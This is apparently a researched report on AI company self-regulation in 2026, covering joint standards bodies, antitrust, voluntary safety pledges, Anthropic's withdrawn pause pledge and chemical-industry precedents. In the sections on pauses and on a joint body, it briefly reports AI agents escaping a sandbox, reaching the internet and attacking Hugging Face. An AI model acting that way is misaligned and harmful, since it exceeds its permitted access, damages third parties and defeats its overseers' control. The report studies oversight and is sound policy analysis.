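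The Authority had probably not launched by 4 December 2026. The Information reported in late September that the companies were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027, and none of the three appears to have announced a launch, although one news aggregator claimed in October that the Authority had launched. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the companies do not seem to have named one.

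### Antitrust law and the interests of large companies

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from working together on safety, such as by running joint safety tests, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. Felstead wants antitrust policy to allow such cooperation without giving up its main principles.

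Some of the Authority's work would carry more legal risk than the rest. A common form for reporting incidents would hardly affect competition. Certifying auditors could affect it if large customers began to require certified audits that small developers could not afford. The riskiest step would be an agreement to release models later or train them more slowly, because it would limit what competitors sell, much as a cartel limits production.

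The companies could reply that they were protecting the public, but that defence may fail. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Federal supervision might have reduced the Authority's legal risk, and Stan reports that the companies originally wanted it, but the White House's plan for supervision stalled.

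Rivals have made the competition argument more bluntly. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes AI's guardrails and whose interests they protect, not whether AI needs them. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made a related complaint about Amodei's proposals for new laws. He argued that audits and similar duties are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small company with many custom models cannot.

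Large companies also stand to gain from the rules they propose. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopoly power, thinks many of their safety concerns are genuine, but that commercial considerations matter too. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate from September that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If the Authority's standards were easy for OpenAI to meet and impossible for the maker of a free model, OpenAI would benefit whatever its motives.

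A standard can still be right despite a conflict of interest. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The Authority could answer some of the criticism by giving smaller developers votes on its standards and charging them lower fees. Cohere backed the Paris call in November, which shows that it will sign a safety pledge when it is included in the discussions.

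### Three pledges in ten weeks

Between 29 September and 4 December 2026, leading companies gave their support to three separate sets of promises or principles.

| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI took part but signed nothing |
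| Governments and others | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; four civil society groups | King Charles III convened the talks; the Ditchley Foundation published the text |
| Notable absentees | Amazon, Microsoft | The US and Chinese governments; Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Meta and xAI, as far as press reports show |
| Main duties | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a review by a board committee | Independent tests, disclosure of risks, early warnings and a way to shut models down | None; ten general principles |
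| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Enforcement | None of its own | None | None |

The White House accord is the most specific. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no published timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and the White House announced dates. According to a Reuters report in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce how they will put in place controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by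 31 January 2027. (The White House lists xAI under the name of its parent company, SpaceX.)

The wording on board review is softer. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance, so holding the meeting in March would not break the commitment.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has named an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. Each company chooses its own, and the Standards Authority, which is supposed to certify auditors, will almost certainly not exist in time. The White House statement doesn't specify what the auditor may see or publish, so Meta could hire a firm that reads its policy documents while Anthropic hires one that inspects its training records, and both would meet the deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*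 reports that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would require officials to settle such details.

The Paris call has more varied signatories and broader commitments. President Macron announced it after a video meeting of about 50 participants. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which draws on the Canadian government's statement, lists all the signatories. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility and accountability throughout the industry, and to develop information sharing and early warnings. The early warnings could matter to Hugging Face, a signatory that had already suffered an AI attack.

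Developers also pledged to disclose known risks and to have a way to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. A directory in a common format would improve on today's scattered system cards and blog posts. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

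Several governments joined the meeting without signing. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary among the participants, and notes that nobody officially represented the EU. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. BetaKit questions how effective the call can be without the United States and China. The call remains open to new signatories.

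The Dumfries House Principles are the least binding of the three. King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions continued under the Ditchley Foundation, which promotes ties between Britain and the United States. The principles aim to set out values and limits for judging later choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* reports that the companies signed no formal document and have no legal obligations under the principles.

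Most of the ten principles are too general for anyone to break, such as the principle that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Two passages in the longer text go further. The first, quoted in The National, is that developers and those who deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A victim's lawyer could cite this against the companies, although the companies could answer that they never signed it. The second, which Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relays from The Guardian, is that absolute limits on biological weapons, on models that copy themselves and on attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to reach a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and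 tech leaders unveil principles*. The principles may prove useful preparation for that agreement if he succeeds.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all three initiatives. If Anthropic discovered that a widely used test environment let agents reach the internet, the Paris call would lead it to warn OpenAI and Microsoft, but Google and Meta have not signed. Anthropic could reach those two through the Forum but would have to contact xAI separately. The auditors hired under the White House accord might be looking for the same fault at each company without knowing that another auditor had already found it.

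### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped or delayed their own work at least three times in 2026. OpenAI did so twice, first after its long-horizon model got out of its sandbox and then for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, as Amodei confirmed in a 30 November essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, summarises that essay and reports that many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released.

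These pauses are evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay that nobody has ordered. The pauses whose length is public were short, and in each case the company decided what to stop and when to resume. Rivals had no duty to wait, so a longer pause might have let another developer move ahead.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this slowed the companies down. On 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down. Less than eight weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release may well have been later than OpenAI had planned, but only the company knows its original schedule.

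### What a joint body could have changed

A shared rule on when to halt a test might have made the most difference. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before they attacked Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue after an alert 14 days before the attack. If the companies had agreed that any such escape halts a test until someone outside the team has reviewed it, those staff would not have had to decide whether to continue. The rule would still have depended on people recognising an escape.

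A joint body could also have checked the safeguards before work resumed. OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model after testing new safeguards on cases it had chosen itself. An outside examiner could have chosen different cases and published whether the model passed. OpenAI would have waited longer, but its staff and rivals would have had more reason to trust the result.

The Standards Authority might be most useful as a source of reliable information about competitors. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on evidence about its rivals that it admits it will often lack. If the Authority examined every member and confirmed that all of them could make strong safety arguments, Anthropic's promise to match their level of protection would take effect. Nobody would have to sign a new pledge, and the Authority would not need the power to punish anyone.

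A joint pause by all the companies would be much harder to arrange. It would carry the greatest antitrust risk and would not bind developers outside the body, including those in China. The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. In a memo of 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The companies' frameworks do not share a definition of faster AI research, so the companies would probably need years to agree on a common measure of superhuman intelligence.

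Amodei now wants Congress to legislate, arguing that only a law can make every company comply. According to Ya Libnan, his proposals include requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and letting the government stop companies from training or releasing a model. At the time, his company, Google and OpenAI were still planning a standards body that would operate without government oversight.

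## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have been making joint promises to governments since 2023. They have mostly kept the ones that require little of them and that outsiders can easily check. For several others, such as protecting models from theft, there is too little public evidence to tell. The most demanding promise, to stop work on a model whose risks a company cannot control, has become weaker.

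### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the request of the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect. There were no penalties for breaking them, and the White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

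*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against each, giving 480 scores.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 4 | 92% | Watermarks or similar marks on images |
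| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | Stating a model's limitations |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 4 | 53% | Giving the government non-public information |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 3 | 35% | Bringing in outside experts |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Training students and workers |
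| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | Covering AI systems in an existing reward programme |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | A programme to detect threats from insiders |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in their published abstract and 53% in their results section.

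The two figures for model weights differ because of an inconsistency about Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the detailed table gives it full marks. The average is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it got full marks, in which case only ten companies scored zero. Companies scored worst on protecting weights either way, and the same inconsistency probably explains most of the gap between the two overall averages.

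### How one indicator was scored

In one commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". This wording is too vague to judge with a yes or no, so Wang and colleagues set two conditions. The company had to say explicitly that it had such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers then collected each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies. They used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed and read the results themselves. Two of them independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

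Only Google and Inflection passed this indicator, on evidence that they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Amazon had described training its employees on fairness and privacy, but it failed because the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered a trust and safety team. The White House never said what would be enough, so someone else could reasonably have set a higher or lower standard.

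### What the scores measure

The scores measure what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis, because they wanted each company to control its own score. A company can therefore score zero for good work it has not disclosed, or receive full marks for something it does badly.

Anthropic, for example, scored zero for limiting access to model weights to the staff who need it. Its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that these tools restricted access to the weights. Anthropic may well have had such limits without publishing them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep details of its security private. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published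 enough to pass, so the others could probably have published more.

The opposite error is harder to detect from a company's own documents. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for attacking its own models to find weaknesses, but Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. These can both be true, because the indicators measure whether a company runs such tests and which risks they cover, not whether it takes enough time over them. Transformer also reported that OpenAI's programme for rewarding outsiders who report flaws excluded flaws in its models, yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment too. OpenAI may have changed the programme in the meantime, or the two sources may have interpreted a vague promise differently.

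Some points required no effort. Anthropic got all four points for labelling images and audio because it made no models that produce them, and those points account for 13 percentage points of its 80% score. All 16 companies passed the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The study does not compare the companies' behaviour with what they would have done without the commitments, so a high score does not show that the promises changed anything.

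The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. Size and staffing are another likely reason. Six of the seven July signatories, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. They are mostly large companies with many people to test models and write up the results. The seventh, the start-up Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average, so signing early seems to have made little difference by itself.

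Forum members also gained points directly from their membership, which counted as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. Two points equal about 7 percentage points, compared with a gap of 34 between members and the other companies.

Nearly two years have passed since the cut-off date, and some scores would now be higher. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the US government's testing institute access to their models, but Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed them too. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia scored zero on protecting model weights, but by December 2025 each had published a framework that includes measures to protect them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These three companies now disclose more, and they may also have changed their practices.

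Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as success, suit each company's business and require companies to report their progress. The White House accord of September 2026 partly follows these recommendations, since it now has deadlines, but it does not define an acceptable audit.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. They committed to publishing a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France, according to the text reproduced in a forum post titled *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The French summit opened on 10 February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to a British government press release preserved by Longterm Wiki. Four more companies joined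 later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who has published a framework. The table shows the position in December 2025.

| Result | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

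Of the 20 signatories, 12 had kept this promise, including 10 of the original 16, though some did so late. An earlier edition of METR's list shows only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia.

The dates suggest that the deadline had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a first version by the end of May 2024, so they had little left to do. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Both companies might have published one eventually without the deadline, but they probably didn't choose the week before the summit by chance.

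Companies had promised to do more than publish a framework. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had signed a pledge that covered development, but their frameworks did not say when they would stop it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) points out that the conditions frameworks do contain can be too vague for outsiders to check.

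The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledge to halt dangerous models but said at the time that "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area and explained their reasons. The final scores are averages of these grades.

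| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh was more substantial, and the experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a full framework more than a year after the deadline.

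The index is a weaker guide to whether companies keep their commitments, because its grades cover much more than that. The experts penalised Mistral partly because its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI, but expressing that opinion breaks no commitment. They also graded companies on military uses of AI, which none of the eight White House commitments covers. One indicator records whether a company took part in the institute's own survey.

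The method also leaves a lot to the experts' judgement, because each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. At least one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The evidence ends before the Hugging Face break-in in July.

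The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. It also says all four once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

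### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented. The company published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic also wrote in the first version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

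On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, compared the two versions in detail.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose risks Anthropic cannot keep acceptable | Anthropic would not train or deploy it, unless a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause |
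| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels of ability ahead | Set out for the next level only |
| Security that could stop a state from stealing a model | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic would have to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | Anthropic removed this threshold |
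| Public information | System cards for new models | Also regular Risk Reports and a list of non-binding safety goals |

The old promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A 2024 revision widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In effect, the new policy reverses the old approach, which started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if its rivals were careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

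Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to AI safety pauses was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It also told reporters that effective regulation was missing, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Another reason for the rewrite was that staff had an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. This is a serious problem with any pledge that a company both makes and judges. The rewrite removed that incentive, but it also removed a duty that might soon have applied, because Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research.

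Some critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion page about the change, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member used the same image in 2026 to describe what the company no longer wanted to do. If the commenter is right, employees had described the policy as more binding than its text was, and people judged Anthropic's conduct by that description.

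Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had released a dangerous model despite its pledge, it would have faced a scandal and possibly action by regulators. They doubt the reaction would be the same if Anthropic admitted in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptable and defended the release anyway. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning because it would have cost Anthropic money. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

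Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical but agrees that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently.

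Honesty about the change makes it easier to forgive, but does not help anyone who relied on the original promise. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while models are far from dangerous and becomes harder to keep as they approach the threshold. Anthropic kept its pledge while doing so was easy and withdrew it as it was becoming difficult. However, it has since delayed training its next model by six weeks, although it had no written duty to do so. Anthropic may behave better than its policy now requires, but outsiders cannot count on that.

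It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. They allow a company to change its approach if it tells the public and explains why, and Anthropic did both. But they also include a promise not to develop or deploy models with uncontrolled risks. That promise does little to constrain companies if they can change their approach until it no longer applies.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

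The other companies have not made the same change as Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute groups them together. The promises in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks still stand, with exceptions that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception.

OpenAI has promised to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards. That promise was also tested in August 2026, when the company was unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI held back a large training run but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

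OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, since it had to halt only once Astra reached the threshold, and by then the company had new safeguards. A critic can answer that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The framework does not settle the matter because it has no rule for what to do while the result is uncertain. The promise did have some effect, since OpenAI accepted a delay that its competitors did not have to match.

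Companies' promises about pausing now depend on other companies pausing too. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but no company offered to go first. According to Future of Life Institute, all of these statements are conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify.

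### Did the promises become law?

Defenders say voluntary commitments were never meant to be the final system. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments were a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than legislators could pass a law, and policymakers could see how possible rules worked in practice. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president for public policy, said the commitments had been a foundation for work with governments around the world.

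California's SB 53 supports this argument. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and SB 53 made such a framework compulsory for large developers. The law also covers protection against theft and the use of outside assessors, which were both in the White House commitments. It came into force in January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first framework. Legislators could require a framework knowing that a dozen companies had already written one.

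The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control, did not become law. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it handles catastrophic risks, but it contains no general ban on developing or deploying such a model. New York's legislators considered a ban on deploying high-risk models and removed it. The promises that became law were mostly about writing and publishing plans, which companies were already doing.

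SB 53 also did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge, although the law had been in force for almost two months. Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the separate framework that California enforces, and companies can revise that framework too. California can punish a company for ignoring its current framework, but the law gives the company no strong reason to keep a burdensome promise when it revises that framework.

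It is also hard to know what legislators would have done without the voluntary commitments. They might have had no workable model to copy, or they might have written something stricter, as California's legislature did in SB 1047. After the governor vetoed that bill, the state passed a law much closer to what the companies had already promised.

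## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Self-regulation has a mixed record in older industries. American chemical companies that joined their industry's safety programme do not seem to have cut pollution faster than other companies, although they may have had fewer accidents. Factories that adopted an international environmental standard probably did somewhat better. The arrangements in nuclear power, aviation and stockbroking have stronger reputations, but there is much less evidence of what they achieved by themselves.

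### Why comparing members with non-members can mislead

Suppose a chemical association asks its members to reduce pollution. Five years later, members have cut their emissions by 30% and other companies by 20%. The programme may have caused the difference, or companies that already planned to buy cleaner equipment may have joined because membership would require little extra of them. Those companies would have made the cuts anyway.

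This problem, called self-selection, can also make a successful programme look like a failure. If the companies with the oldest and dirtiest plants join because they need help or better publicity, they could improve a great deal through the programme and still perform worse than companies that didn't join.

Researchers have several ways to deal with self-selection:

- A fixed-effects model compares each company with itself before and after it joined. This removes the influence of anything about the company that stays the same, but it reveals little if few companies joined or left during the study.
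- A difference-in-differences model subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. If members went from 100 tonnes to 70 and non-members from 80 to 60, the estimated effect is (70 − 100) − (60 − 80) = −10 tonnes. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
- An instrumental variable is something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on the result. Researchers use it to isolate the part of membership that has nothing to do with how clean the company already was.
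- Matching pairs each member with a similar non-member. It cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's carelessness could hurt careful companies too. Nash observes that trade associations have written environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

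Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures a company should have, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Every year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but never had.

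*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three problems that a self-regulation programme must overcome. Companies with poor records may join to improve their image (adverse selection). Members may do less than they promised when nobody can check (moral hazard). And a company may leave the costly work to others while sharing the benefits of a better reputation (free riding).

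King and Lenox published their test of the programme in 2000. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions every year. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product:

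relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than expected. The score lets researchers compare a large paint factory with a small fertiliser plant without simply concluding that the larger one pollutes more.

Companies whose plants polluted more than similar plants were more likely to join, as were larger companies and those with well-known names. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was only 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. When King and Lenox used fixed effects, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warn against claiming too confidently that the programme did harm, but neither method showed any benefit.

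Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. In one of King and Lenox's models, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after Responsible Care began, but by only about 2 points among members. They cautiously suggest a possible explanation, that the programme directed public attention towards the companies that had stayed out.

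Membership could also have given companies a reason to take less care. King and Lenox describe it as a kind of insurance, since after a spill a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had taken normal precautions. If outsiders can't tell which members have followed the programme, even those that haven't get this protection.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that the earlier results could settle the question. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the fixed-effects model had little variation in membership to use. King and Lenox had also estimated plant sizes partly from a figure for yearly changes in production, which factories reported very inconsistently. For example, a 20% fall in output might be entered as 0.8, 8 or 80.

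Their own study used the circumstances of a company's other plants as instrumental variables. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care would become cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure would not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. The researchers could then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join. This method assumes that cleaner methods do not spread between a company's plants, an assumption the researchers checked with statistical tests.

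The version of the study published in 2013 found that plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme, a difference equal to about four years of pollution reduction at the sector's average rate. An earlier draft, based on fewer plants, found no clear difference in most tests and increases of 7% to 9% in some. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

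The results for accidents were better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. Their instrumental variable was pressure from regulators over pollution, which they argue makes a company more likely to join without otherwise affecting its accident rate. But a company under such pressure might also replace old equipment and have fewer accidents as a result. When they used matching instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even so, they put the savings at $180 million a year.

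A company has more to gain from preventing an explosion than from reducing routine emissions, because an explosion can destroy its plant and stop production. King and Lenox expected shared advice to help most with improvements that also benefit the company making them. This could explain why the same programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

### What outside audits changed

Responding to Lenox's research in the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, a Responsible Care executive said that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

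The association announced that year that independent auditors would have to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that certification began in 2005 and that members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years.

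This change allowed a better test because researchers could compare members before and after the audits began, using other chemical companies as a control group. The final version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

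| Study | Sample | What the researchers measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Yearly improvement in toxic emissions | Slower among members; not significant with fixed effects |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher at members' plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents | 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 fewer with matching |
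| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after compulsory audits | None discernible |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after compulsory audits | None significant |

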